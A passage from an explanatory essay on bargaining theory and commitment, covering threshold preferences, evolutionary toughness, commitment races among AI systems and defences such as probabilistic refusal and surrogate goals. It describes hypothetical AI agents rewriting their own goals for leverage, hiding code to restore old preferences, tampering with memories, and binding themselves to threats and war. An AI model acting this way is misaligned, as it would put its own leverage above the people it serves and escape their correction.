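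But being able to prove what you say can also be a disadvantage. In their example, a castle is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if he knows it is strong, destroys it if he knows it is weak, and only raids the fields if he can't tell. An owner known to lie can't persuade anyone that the castle is strong, so he always suffers a raid. An owner who can't lie announces that the castle is strong when it is, so his silence reveals when it is weak, and he loses it half the time. If a raid does 10 units of damage and losing the castle does 100, the liar always loses 10, while the honest owner loses 50 on average.

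An agent that can prove what it will accept is in a similar position to the honest owner. If B knows that A could prove it had a threshold, but A offers no proof, B can conclude that A has no threshold. A then loses whatever it might have gained from B's uncertainty.

### Changing back

If A can rewrite itself once, it can presumably do so again, so B might hold out in the hope that A will restore its old preferences and take the $50. But the changed A now makes that decision, and it regards $50 as worse than nothing. Restoring the old preferences would lead to a deal it doesn't want, so it has the same kind of reason to keep its new goals that it had to keep its original ones.

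That leaves changes that the new A doesn't choose. Before it adopts the threshold, the old A could hide code that will later restore its original preferences. This would be ideal for A if B never suspected it, because A would get $80 if B gave in and could fall back on $50 if B didn't. Once B suspects it, however, B will treat the threshold as a temporary bluff and wait for A's original preferences to return.

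The changed A also has reason to worry about such a mechanism. In a story that opens the paper by Miller and his co-authors, an AI with altered goals realises that its earlier self may have planted one and then tampered with its memories. It uses considerable resources looking for the hidden code, and briefly considers destroying itself. The original change is less worthwhile because of the resources this search uses, and because others will trust the new values less if they think the old ones may return.

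Somebody else might also change A back. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* sets aside the possibility that an agent's creator restores its utility function. B can't ignore that possibility so easily, because if A works for a company that would like the $50 and keeps a copy of the original A, B may negotiate with the company instead. The company is then like the third party who could release Schelling's buyer from his bet.

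Another danger is that A will keep changing in ways its original preferences would reject. Miller et al. imagine an AI that wants only paperclips forming an alliance with one that wants only thumbtacks. Each changes its utility function to value both equally, because it expects the change to serve its original goal. They then meet a more dangerous AI that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their shared values, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than all the lost paperclips, so both agree. The first AI now hates paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted, after two voluntary changes that each looked good at the time.

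As a safeguard, they suggest that an agent changing its utility function can include a strong aversion to any later change that would leave it worse off by the original function. If A has adopted a threshold preference, a rule that only forbids such changes doesn't weaken its position. But requiring A to change back whenever its original preferences favoured doing so would ruin the threshold, because they would favour it as soon as B held out.

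### Agents that don't need leverage

An agent that can take what it wants has little reason to alter itself. If A could seize the whole $100 at a cost of $5, it would already be sure of at least $95, so a threshold could gain it at most another $5. Miller and his co-authors think that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in its world would probably keep its utility function. This limits the argument, but not for agents that have to deal with others of similar strength.

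At the other extreme, they describe a world in which many AIs with the same technology compete for barely enough resources and can't agree to restrain themselves. Suppose an agent gets more resources the more of its utility function it devotes to influencing others. Any agent that holds back will die out, so the survivors will have given up nearly everything they originally cared about. This follows from the assumptions, but they are severe. The conclusion fails if the agents can enforce a limit on how far they change, or if some have an advantage that lets them survive without changing.

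### What evolution does with tough preferences

In that world, competition shapes preferences as much as choice does. Economists have modeled a similar process in people. People in these models act on their preferences, but the preferences that spread are those that bring the largest material rewards. Material reward is the measure of success, even for someone trying to achieve something else, just as A's original preferences are here.

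Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, apply this to buyers and sellers. Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004), in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, restate the model with an example. Each side privately knows its own value for the good, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A tough seller comes to value the good a little more than it is really worth to her, and a tough buyer a little less. Each side can observe the other's toughness, but not the other's exact value, and adjusts its behaviour.

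In the example, both sides submit sealed offers. If neither side is tough, they trade only when the good is worth at least 0.25 more to the buyer than to the seller, which happens 28% of the time. A seller who is tough while the buyer is not can raise her average profit by about 5%, and the buyer's profit then falls by about 30%. The buyer has the same incentive to be tough, so in equilibrium each side shifts its valuation by 0.1, and they trade only 18% of the time. The total gain from trade drops from about 0.141 to 0.108, and both sides are worse off than if neither had been tough.

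Heifetz and Segev prove that, for a large class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough. A bargainer tougher than that would lose too many deals. The restated version of the result requires each side's average profit per completed trade to be less than a third of the full range of values, which holds if fairly modest deals have a reasonable chance of going through. The result gives some support to the idea that an agent could gain by hardening its preferences, but much less to the idea that it could gain by making its stake indivisible. The model doesn't test indivisibility directly, since a bargainer in it can only shift its valuation up or down and can't adopt a threshold.

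Traders also become tougher when there is more to win. Heifetz and colleagues consider a third party that pays both sides when they reach a deal, as some aid donors do. In their example, the best payment to each trader would be a sixth of the full range if preferences were fixed. But the payment makes the traders tougher, so the best amount is a third, and each side's bias rises from 0.1 to about 0.17.

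All of this assumes that toughness is visible. In *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, Poulsen (2003) studies the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it. If the proposer can't directly observe whether a responder has committed to rejecting low offers, evolution eliminates the tough responders, probably because they receive the same offers as everyone else and turn some of them down. But in a two-stage game where both players make demands, Poulsen finds that toughness survives and can waste almost everything there is to divide.

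Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) study observability more generally. Their players meet at random to play a game and may have any preferences over its outcomes. They see each other's preferences always, never or some of the time. If preferences are never visible, any stable outcome is one that purely self-interested players could also reach in equilibrium. If they are always visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning the population couldn't do better by playing differently.

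The second result seems to clash with the wasteful toughness in Heifetz and Segev's model, probably because Dekel and his colleagues allow many more kinds of preference. Newcomers can then invade a wasteful population by behaving like everyone else towards outsiders but cooperating when they recognise each other. A self-modifying agent would also have a wide choice of preferences, and might find some that serve it better than toughness.

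They also found that even a small chance of seeing the other player's preferences can upset equilibria that are stable when preferences are hidden. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that this depends on the quality of the information. In the original result, players seldom learn anything, but when they do, they learn the other's preferences exactly. If the signal is instead almost uninformative, all strict equilibria (those in which anyone who deviates does worse) remain stable, however often players receive it. "Partially observable", the third condition in Miller and his co-authors' account, therefore covers two different situations. An occasional full inspection of an agent's code could change how others treat it, while constant vague hints from its behaviour might not.

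### When dignity raises the price of a deal

People can also become unwilling to compromise because of what a compromise would tell them about themselves. In *Over My Dead Body*, Bénabou and Tirole (2009) model this with two partners, such as spouses or a firm and its workers. Each has high or low ability, and the partnership does well only if both have high ability. When it does badly, both know at the time of the negotiation who is to blame, but they may later forget. If so, they judge their own worth by how the negotiation ended. Each cares about both his income and what he will later believe about himself or his prospects.

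Suppose two partners produce 95 together, while alone the more able one would get 60 and the less able one 30. They gain 5 by staying together. Without concerns about self-image, both would accept any deal that gives the weaker partner between 30 and 35. But if the weaker partner accepts such a share, he admits he was the problem. If he demands an equal share and the partnership breaks up, and if both are sure to forget the truth, he can later believe he is worth 45, the average of 60 and 30.

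If he cares a quarter as much about this belief as about his income, the least he will accept rises from 30 to 33. If he cares half as much, it rises to 35, and if he cares more than that, no deal is possible. So at low levels of concern, dignity has the same effect as a modest threshold. Bénabou and Tirole don't say which of the acceptable deals the partners will choose, so the weaker partner may or may not get more. They prove that breakdown becomes more likely as people care more about their self-image and as their memories become less reliable.

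Breakdown doesn't raise average self-esteem either. The partners in the model know that they may have forgotten something and allow for it, so whatever self-esteem the weaker partner gains, someone more able or more honest loses. No gain offsets the lost output. Bénabou and Tirole sketch one exception, in which self-confidence helps people persevere at a later task. If self-control problems are moderate, the boost to the weaker partner can be worth more than the damage to the stronger one.

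Nobody in this model sets out to gain leverage, and the effect depends entirely on forgetting. If both partners are certain to remember who was to blame, the weaker one's minimum stays at 30, however much he cares about his dignity. The same would be true of an agent with complete and reliable records of its past, so it couldn't make a stake indivisible this way unless it also tampered with those records.

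## When both sides bind themselves: standoffs and commitment races

If A can adopt a threshold of $80, B probably can too. Suppose both decide at the same time, and each learns the other's choice only when they meet to divide the $100. If neither has bound itself, they split the money evenly. If only one has, it gets $80 and the other takes the remaining $20. If both have, no split satisfies both and they get nothing.

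| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | A $50, B $50 | A $20, B $80 |
| A binds itself | A $80, B $20 | $0 each |

Game theorists call this structure Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A does best to bind itself if B stays flexible, and to stay flexible if B binds itself. There are therefore two stable outcomes, each with one party bound and the other giving way, but nothing in the game favours one outcome over the other.

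In a third equilibrium, each party binds itself with probability *b*. A party would choose at random only if binding and staying flexible had the same expected payoff. If B binds itself with probability *b*, A expects 80(1 − *b*) dollars from binding and 20*b* + 50(1 − *b*) from staying flexible. These are equal when *b* is 0.6. Both parties then bind themselves 36% of the time, exactly one does 48% of the time, and neither does 16% of the time. Each expects $32, which is $18 less than if binding were impossible.

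This also applies when no agent chooses at random but A is unsure what kind of agent it will meet, for example because 60% of the agents around it have adopted the threshold.

A higher threshold lowers each party's expected payoff. If the threshold is *t* dollars, the same calculation gives *b* = (*t* − 50)/50, and each party expects *t*(100 − *t*)/50 dollars.

| Threshold each can adopt | Chance that each adopts it | Chance of a clash | What each expects |
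|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 0.20 | 4% | $48 |
| $80 | 0.60 | 36% | $32 |
| $90 | 0.80 | 64% | $18 |
| $99 | 0.98 | 96% | $2 |

Binding becomes more common as the threshold rises because yielding is worth less. A party that yields to a demand for $99 gets only $1, so it may as well bind itself and gamble that the other side is flexible.

Having a fallback doesn't necessarily prevent a standoff. In Fearon's version of the example, each side can get $30 by fighting. If the threshold is $70, a party that gives way also gets $30, so it loses nothing by binding itself too. Each side then does at least as well by binding itself, whatever the other does, and if both do so, they fight.

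The parties could avoid this by tossing a coin beforehand to decide which of them may bind itself, and each would then average $50. Without such an arrangement, each would like to bind itself first and make sure the other sees it, because that is worth $80, compared with $32 for choosing without knowing the other's choice and $20 for choosing second.

A moderate threshold does much less harm. Ellingsen, in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, finds that when everyone knows the size of the stake, evolution favours agents that accept half but refuse anything less. Two such agents can always make a deal, while an agent that insists on $80 gets nothing from either. More flexible behaviour tends to appear when the environment is noisy.

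### Why bargainers risk an impasse

In the game above, a binding always holds. Real bindings are less reliable, and Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) showed that this can lead two rational bargainers to knowingly risk an impasse. Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) presents a slightly simpler version of the model. Both parties announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the stake, each party either sticks to its own demand or accepts what the other has left for it. Backing down may harm a party, for instance because a leader's public will punish a retreat, but each party learns how much it would be harmed only after making its demand.

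Suppose each party has probability *q* of getting stuck, meaning that backing down would cost it more than the whole stake is worth. Otherwise, it can back down at no cost. In Crawford's model these costs stay private, but Dutta also studies a version in which both become public after the parties make their demands, which makes the temptation easier to see.

Suppose *q* is 0.3 and the parties plan to ask for $50 each. If A asks for $99 instead, there is a 21% chance that A gets stuck and B doesn't. B then takes $1 rather than nothing, and A gets $99. There is a 70% chance that A is free and can still accept the $50 that B's demand leaves for it. There is a 9% chance that both are stuck and get nothing. On average A gets at least $55.79, which is more than the $50 it would get by keeping to the plan.

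B can make the same calculation. Dutta proves that if *q* is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement. For any *q*, there is also an equilibrium in which the parties fail to agree with probability *q*², the chance that both get stuck.

Overreaching is tempting here because the binding often fails. If it does, A is still free to back down, and it does so having lost nothing by trying.

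Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, get a starker result. In their model, trying to bind itself to a demand slightly lowers a party's payoff, and the attempt succeeds with probability *q* whatever the demand. If *q* is below 1, only one outcome remains after they repeatedly eliminate strategies that always do worse than some alternative. Both parties try to bind themselves to demanding everything, and they end in conflict with probability *q*².

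Suppose a party whose attempt alone succeeds takes all $100, and the two split the money evenly if both attempts fail. Ignoring the small cost of trying, each expects 100*q*(1 − *q*) + 50(1 − *q*)², which simplifies to 50(1 − *q*²). That is $37.50 at *q* = 0.5 and $9.50 at *q* = 0.9. Better binding technology therefore leaves both parties worse off when both have it, although either would gain from being the only one to have it.

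Neither party can do better by staying flexible. At *q* = 0.9, a flexible party gets $50 if the other's attempt to commit fails and nothing if it succeeds, because the other demands everything. It averages $5, compared with $9.50 if it tries to commit too. In the $80 game, a flexible party could count on at least $20.

This changes if attempts never fail, because a party that knows the other is bound gains nothing by paying to bind itself too. Ellingsen and Miettinen then find three possible outcomes. One party takes everything in two of them, and conflict is highly likely in the third. If binding costs $1 in the $100 example, each party in the third outcome binds itself 98% of the time and they clash 96% of the time. *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen 2007), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that the only workable alternative to conflict is a very unequal relationship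 in which one side has authority over the other. The parties can't reach an efficient compromise even with no limits on side payments.

Very weak bindings do little damage. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that as both parties' power to commit themselves shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches a generalised Nash solution, which can weight the parties unequally. People may also be less aggressive than the models predict. Chlass and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025) reports an experiment in which responders used the power to bind themselves less than predicted.

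More parties make the problem worse if all of them must agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) models a negotiation in which each party declares before every round the smallest share it will vote for, and each declaration becomes binding with a fixed probability. Under a unanimity rule, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone makes the most aggressive declaration possible, hoping that no one else's becomes binding. The parties can then reach a deal only if at most one declaration becomes binding. If each does so half the time, three parties reach a deal in a given round 50% of the time, but five do so only 19% of the time.

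If the rule requires one vote fewer than unanimity, the delay disappears. The proposer leaves out the party that demands the most, so everyone has reason to demand less. Making yourself inflexible therefore pays off only if the others can't go ahead without you, which is always true in a two-party dispute.

### When backing down has a price

Other models predict immediate agreement even though both parties can bind themselves. Muthoo's *A Bargaining Model Based on the Commitment Tactic* (1996) assumes that both sides know in advance how much each would lose by backing down, and that this loss grows with the size of the concession. Dutta's *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012) assumes the same in a game with one round of demands and one chance to concede.

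Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and each pays a penalty of $1 for every dollar it gets below its demand. A plans to demand $80 and expects B to ask for $20. But B could ask for $45, which would put their combined demands $25 over the total. If A then backed down, it would get $55 and pay a $25 penalty, leaving it with $30, which is better than nothing. If B backed down, it would get $20 and pay $25, which is worse than nothing. So B sticks to its demand and A gives in, because A's large demand has left B too little to make backing down worthwhile, while A can still gain by doing so.

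With this penalty, A can get anything from a third to two-thirds of the stake in equilibrium. If each party's penalty is $9 per dollar, A gets between about $47 and $53. Muthoo finds that a party's share rises with its penalty for conceding. If the penalty is $9 for A and $3 for B, A gets between $69 and $77, and its share approaches $75 as both penalties grow in the same proportion.

The parties agree immediately because neither expects to gain by making a demand and then abandoning it. A party that foresees a retreat can ask for less at the start and avoid the penalty. Because both know the penalties, neither can hope, as parties can in Crawford's model, that it will be unable to back down while the other still can.

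Dutta's 2011 paper shows that uncertainty alone doesn't restore the conflict. If the costs can take any value within a range, and each side later observes them with a slight error, a higher demand makes it harder for the opponent to concede, and demanding everything is never an equilibrium. If both sides also face the same cost, they always agree. Ellingsen and Miettinen reach the opposite result because in their model the chance that a binding holds doesn't depend on how much the party demands.

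*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) extends the analysis to bargaining over many rounds. If the parties know each other well enough to abandon any plan that would leave both worse off, they agree immediately. Otherwise, they may delay, starting with extreme demands and gradually softening them.

These models offer limited reassurance to an agent that can rewrite its preferences. In most of them, though not in Dutta's 2011 paper, a small concession brings only a small penalty, but an agent with a threshold preference minds a $1 shortfall as much as a large one. The models also assume that in equilibrium each party correctly predicts the other's demand. If the penalties for conceding are very high and A expects a 60-40 split in its favor while B expects an even one, both will stick to their demands and get nothing.

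The outcome also depends on how long a binding lasts. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, study parties that take turns making offers and can bind themselves for one round at a time, at a small cost that rises with the share they insist on. The parties agree in the first round. The proposer doesn't bind itself, because it can offer whatever the responder has committed to, as long as that is better than waiting. The responder knows this and commits to the most the proposer would concede. If a one-round delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%, there are many possible rounds, and binding costs almost nothing, the proposer gets about $47 and the responder about $53.

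Longer-lasting bindings cause delay. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), both parties begin by committing to incompatible offers, and each commitment may lapse over time. The first party whose commitment lapses makes a deal. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster. If A and B have rewritten their values and the new values never lapse, they have no lapse to wait for.

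### How a commitment race starts

In most of these models, the parties bind themselves at a fixed moment. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) asks what happens when the parties can choose how early to bind themselves.

His argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore how the options came about. He calls them "bullies" because they will make a threat if they expect the victim to give in and not retaliate. He also calls them "cowards" because they will give in to a credible threat when resisting would leave them worse off, unless they have a reputation to protect. If two such agents meet, the first to commit itself can largely dictate what the other does.

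Learning about the other party can therefore hurt. Suppose that, in the $80 game, B can look at A before deciding whether to bind itself. If A doesn't know this and still binds itself 60% of the time, looking raises B's average from $32 to $44, because B takes $20 when A is bound and $80 when A isn't. But if A knows that B will look, A will bind itself, and B will see this and settle for $20. B would do better, averaging $32, if it couldn't look and A knew that.

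In a commitment race, an agent can commit "first" even if it acts later in calendar time. Kokotajlo thinks of each agent as having its own timeline, along which it learns about others and makes choices, and at each point it yields to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent built in 2040 could come "before" one built in 2030 if it binds itself without considering its rivals and the older agent predicts this and adapts.

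Each agent has a reason to bind itself while it still knows little. It also has a reason to wait, because an agent that has thought longer makes better commitments. Kokotajlo claims that the first reason makes agents commit earlier than would be best for all of them together, not that it always outweighs the second. They would all choose more wisely if they all waited, but an agent that waits alone may find that the others have already decided what it will get.

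He gives an example in which two AI systems each think for a while about game theory, then modify themselves to resist and severely punish anyone who bullies them. One counts a demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

The disagreement can be very small. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and A values money in proportion to its amount while B values it in proportion to its square root. The Nash solution gives A $66.67 and B $33.33. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A $61.80 and B $38.20. If A insists on its Nash share and B on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, their demands exceed the total by $4.87, and they lose the whole $100. If each had adopted the other's rule, $4.87 would have been left over. Neither could have known which rule would favour it before knowing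 whom it would meet.

Kokotajlo thinks self-modification makes commitment races more dangerous among AI systems than among people. A person can rarely make a lifelong commitment at will, while an AI might do it by changing its code. An AI may also find it easier to prove that it has committed itself, and some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. Reputation may matter less to them, for instance if they don't believe there are other powerful agents that would bully them for showing weakness.

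He also considers whether an AI that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for so many similar arguments that it could never become dangerous. He hopes so, but wouldn't rely on it.

He describes the post's claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and doesn't say that disaster is the default. The simple games above support part of the argument, since they show that being first is an advantage and that two parties that bind themselves blindly sometimes clash. They don't show how much thinking an agent would give up to be early, and the case for a race depends on that.

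### What an indivisible stake adds to a race

A commitment race concerns when a party binds itself, and manufactured indivisibility is one thing it can bind itself to. Either can occur without the other. Schelling's house buyer claimed the whole disputed amount without racing anyone. Two agents could race to adopt a rule of refusing anything less than half, and if they met, they would split the money evenly.

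But if parties are going to bind themselves in haste, treating the stake as indivisible is the worst commitment they can make. Suppose the stake is $100 and B, knowing nothing about A, has already fixed its minimum, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If A's minimum is $50, they can still make a deal half the time. If it is $80, they can do so one time in five. If A insists on the whole $100, they can make a deal only if B's minimum is zero, so no deal is possible if B also insists on everything.

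How the two sides bind themselves determines what happens after a clash. Suppose A and B have each made a bet like the house buyer's, which would make accepting less than $80 ruinous. Both still want the even split, so they have good reason to work together to find the people who can release them from their bets.

If A and B have instead adopted threshold preferences, neither wants to be released. No split gives both of them $80, so by their new preferences every split leaves at least one of them worse off than no deal, and the bargaining range is empty. By their original preferences, each has lost $50, but neither acts on those preferences any more.

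The two could still agree to an enforceable coin toss for the whole $100 if they don't dread losing too much. Suppose each regards any share under $80 as *L* dollars worse than no deal. The toss is then worth 50 − *L*/2 to each, so both will agree to it if *L* is below 100. Above that, they prefer no deal. A strong dread of losing, which protects a party's demand from lotteries when only that party is bound, therefore leaves them without a deal when both are bound.

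An agent in a race would therefore do better to bind itself to something moderate and keep some way of changing course. But each precaution reduces its leverage over an opponent that is still flexible. An agent that expects to commit first will be tempted to leave them out, and so will its rival.

### Would advanced agents avoid the race?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had developed his own decision theory, replied to Kokotajlo in the comments that commitment races happen only among agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. If someone demanded $6 out of $10 from him and he thought $5 was fair, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so demanding $6 would earn slightly less on average than asking for $5. This is one of several possible refusal policies. He expects sufficiently intelligent agents to find some sane version of this reasoning for every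 case.

Kokotajlo largely agrees that truly rational agents would cope with commitment races. He worries about the AI systems that people actually build. An expert asked to define rationality today would probably describe an agent that responds to other agents' behaviour in whatever way serves it best, and such an agent can get caught in a race. Developers might build one on purpose, or an AI might pick up this idea of rationality early from its surroundings. By the time it could make itself wiser, it might already have made its commitments.

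Yudkowsky's policy also works only if the other party takes it into account before binding itself. In the $80 game, B would give in slightly less than 62.5% of the time, so A would expect less than the $50 it could have had by staying flexible. But if A has already bound itself, B averages about $12.50 by following the policy, compared with $20 for giving in. The policy discourages future demands, but it also makes some deals fail when the parties can no longer rescue them.

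Several commenters pointed out that the other side may also have adopted its demand as a policy, based on its own idea of fairness, and may punish anyone whose idea differs. Yudkowsky answered that he would refuse an opponent that tried to win by being one step more sophisticated than he was. One commenter replied that both sides would lose the money if he refused. The commenter also saw no reason to expect most advanced agents to share Yudkowsky's view of which demands deserve a refusal, because their views may depend on what they happened to believe early on.

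Another commenter doubted that agents need to commit blindly. They could make conditional commitments, such as "I will insist on $80 unless I meet an agent that has already committed to the same". Kokotajlo thinks the same problem then arises in choosing the exceptions. An agent needs time to choose them well, and in that time it may realise that some opponents will threaten it no matter what, and give in by making an exception for them.

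Refusing to look at the opponent has a similar difficulty. A driver in Chicken who wears a blindfold can't see the other driver throw away the steering wheel, so the gesture has no effect on him. But Kokotajlo points out that wearing a blindfold is itself a commitment to act on what the driver already believed. If both drivers guess wrongly about each other, they still crash.

Much of the dispute concerns updatelessness, which means acting on the policy one would have chosen before learning anything about the situation. In the $80 game, an ordinary agent takes the $20 once it learns that A has bound itself. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best before it learned this. If A can predict that policy and binds itself only against agents that give in, the better policy is to refuse, because A will then stay flexible and split the money evenly. The updateless agent will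 therefore refuse even if it does meet a bound opponent.

Whether that policy is worthwhile depends on the mix of opponents. Suppose a fraction *r* of them are bound to demand $80 whatever anyone else does, and the rest bind themselves only against agents that give in. An agent that gives in always gets $20, and one that refuses gets an average of $50(1 − *r*), so refusing is better if *r* is below 0.6. An agent that becomes updateless keeps acting on the estimate of *r* it had at that time, even after better evidence arrives.

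Updatelessness doesn't obviously end the race. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and argues that agents have strong reasons to do it as soon as possible. No real agent can work out every consequence of what it knows, so it must decide how long to think before doing so. Thinking about game theory can reveal what other agents are likely to do, and once an agent knows that, it may have lost the chance to influence them. He considers the pressure to commit early greatest in acausal bargaining, in which agents that may never communicate base their choices on predictions of each other's reasoning.

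Some of the commenters see less reason to hurry, because they think an updateless agent can wait until it faces a threat and then ask what it would have committed to if it had considered the situation in advance with its present intelligence. Kokotajlo objects that it's unclear how much of the agent's present knowledge to include in that question. If the agent includes what it now knows about the threat, it may decide that giving in was the best plan. If it leaves out too much, it may bind itself to something it can already see is foolish. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad he couldn't make the resolution binding.

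In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit told a story about two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and uses a bomb to enslave the other. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since nobody would knowingly threaten such a person. Then the master briefly forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The slave ignores him, and both die.

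Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to acquire this disposition, but irrational to act on it once he faced a threat he knew was real. A defender of updatelessness would say that if the policy was right, so was following it, even in the rare case where it led to disaster. Parfit's slave had at least improved his prospects by changing, because his master could normally see the change, but an agent that binds itself before anyone knows about it can't count on the same benefit.

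Nobody in the exchange offered a general solution. One commenter, who wrote some of the original descriptions of updateless decision theory, said he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others had got stuck at about the same place. He also thought it possible that agents can do no better than to race as cleverly as they can while trading where possible.

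Kokotajlo has since become more hopeful. He points out that demanding too much is a good strategy only if most other agents give in. An agent that expects many others to resist exploitation should also expect fights and wasted resources, and the others might even join forces against it. He thinks agents that understand this will tend to move away from the narrow reasoning that starts races, and that AI systems will probably handle conflicts better than people do. He still counts the problem among his highest priorities, partly because AI systems that learn bargaining from people, or defer to them, may be no better at it than people are.

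## How the other side can remove the advantage

A benefits from its threshold of $80 only if B gives in to it. B can therefore protect itself with a policy that makes the threshold unprofitable, as long as A can foresee that policy before binding itself. B can also try to make clashes less harmful for both sides, though this may leave A's advantage intact.

### Bargaining with the original preferences

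B's most direct policy is to work out what A wanted before it changed its preferences and offer the deal they would have reached then. In the $100 example, B offers $50, however much A now hates any share under $80. A refuses, and both get nothing. If A foresees this, it will keep its old preferences and take the $50.

The policy costs B $20 whenever A has changed its preferences anyway. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), explains why B might accept that cost. Suppose A has in effect turned itself into a rock with an ultimatum written on it. B's refusal makes no difference to the rock, but it punishes A's earlier decision to become one. The commenter doubts that hiding this decision would help for long, because if most rocks were once bargainers, others would come to suspect every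 rock.

But an agent that has always wanted at least $80 would also leave with nothing, so B needs a way to tell the two apart. One test is whether the agent would want the preference if nobody could respond to it. A's threshold fails this test because, if B didn't know about it and offered an even split, it would only make A turn down $50. A family that refuses to sell part of a graveyard passes, because it would care about the graves even if no buyer ever came.

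B has to apply the test to A's original preferences. The changed A now regards $50 as worse than nothing, so it would honestly say that it wants its threshold whether or not anyone responds. B therefore needs a reliable record of what A wanted before the change, which A has an incentive to falsify. Shlomi points out in a forum comment that any bargaining method that always picks an efficient deal is vulnerable to lies about utility functions.

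Mixed motives are harder to deal with. Suppose A would sincerely have refused anything under $60, and then raised its threshold to $80 for leverage. B should respect the $60 threshold and ignore the increase, but possibly nobody, including A, knows how much of the $80 is sincere.

The test also catches preferences that do B no harm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a goal that an owner gives an AI agent to make threats less dangerous. Suppose Alice might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob tells his agent to care as much about stopping her from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, and Bob's business is unharmed if she carries out the threat.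 Bob wants his agent to have this goal only because Alice will respond to it, yet she has no reason to object.

B should therefore also ask whether the change leaves it worse off than it would have been with the original A. The threshold leaves B worse off, since B gets $20 instead of $50, but a surrogate goal doesn't.

An agent built with a threshold has no earlier preferences to go back to, but B can ask the same question about its maker. A company that gives its negotiating agent a threshold in order to get better prices is in the same position as an A that rewrote itself. An evolved preference may have no maker to ask about. In the evolutionary models described earlier, toughness spreads because opponents respond to it, although no individual adopts it for that reason.

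Agents can also exploit any exemption for innocent cases. In Chicken, a sensible driver swerves for an opponent whose car never had a steering wheel. If drivers treat that opponent better than one who threw his wheel out of the window, future drivers have a reason to order cars without steering wheels.

### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

B can make a demand for $80 unprofitable by refusing it often enough, without knowing why A is making it. Under the policy Yudkowsky proposed in the exchange on commitment races, B accepts an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that A would do better to ask for a fair share. If B accepts a demand for $80 with probability 0.6, A expects $48 and would do better to ask for $50. B expects $12 from each such demand, whereas it would get nothing by always refusing.

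| A's demand | B accepts with probability | What A expects | What B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 | $50 | $50 |
| $60 | 0.82 | $49.20 | $32.80 |
| $80 | 0.60 | $48 | $12 |
| $90 | 0.52 | $46.80 | $5.20 |
| $99 | 0.47 | $46.53 | $0.47 |

With these probabilities, A loses a little more for each step away from the even split. Both sides lose little from a small overreach, which could be an honest mistake.

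To set its probabilities of accepting A's demands, B has to know what A gets if they don't agree. Each probability must stay below the break-even value worked out earlier for one-sided binding. In the example where A expects $40 from fighting, if A demands $80, B must accept less than half the time. If B has no idea what A's fallback is, it can't calculate this limit and may have to refuse outright.

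A must also have only one try. If A can repeat its demand after a refusal, and B accepts with probability 0.6 each time, A succeeds within two tries 84% of the time and gets an average of $67.20. A would benefit in the same way from having other people to ask. In the 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky warns that a worse deal doesn't discourage a buyer who can go next door and get the same offer again.

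The worse a breakdown is for A, the less often B has to refuse, but refusing can still be expensive for B. Suppose a failed deal costs each side $1,000. B then has to refuse a demand for $80 only about 3% of the time, but at that rate it loses about $11 on average, while giving in every time would earn it $20.

This refusal is itself a binding if B would otherwise prefer to give in. As the previous section showed, when A is already bound, B does worse by following the policy than by taking the $20. B therefore needs something that keeps it from giving in, such as a commitment, a changed preference, or a decision theory under which it follows the best policy.

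However, B's commitment to refuse is less dangerous than A's threshold, because two agents with B's policy split the money evenly as long as they agree about what is fair, whereas two agents with $80 thresholds always clash.

### When the parties disagree about what is fair

In a 2013 post, Yudkowsky considers two agents that each honestly think the other is asking for too much. They get 8 points each if they never cooperate. The first agent thinks a fair result would be 12 each, while the second thinks it would be 11 for the first and 13 for itself. If the first agent accepts the second's split, other agents will learn to claim a different idea of fairness. But it can safely accept a deal that gives it 10 and the second agent 11, because the second agent then gets less than the 12 it would have got under the first agent's rule.

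Yudkowsky suggests that each agent prepare a list of acceptable deals, starting with the one it considers fair. Each deal after that is worse for both sides, and the agents look for a deal that appears on both lists. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later post, generalises the idea by giving each player its own "fair set", the outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

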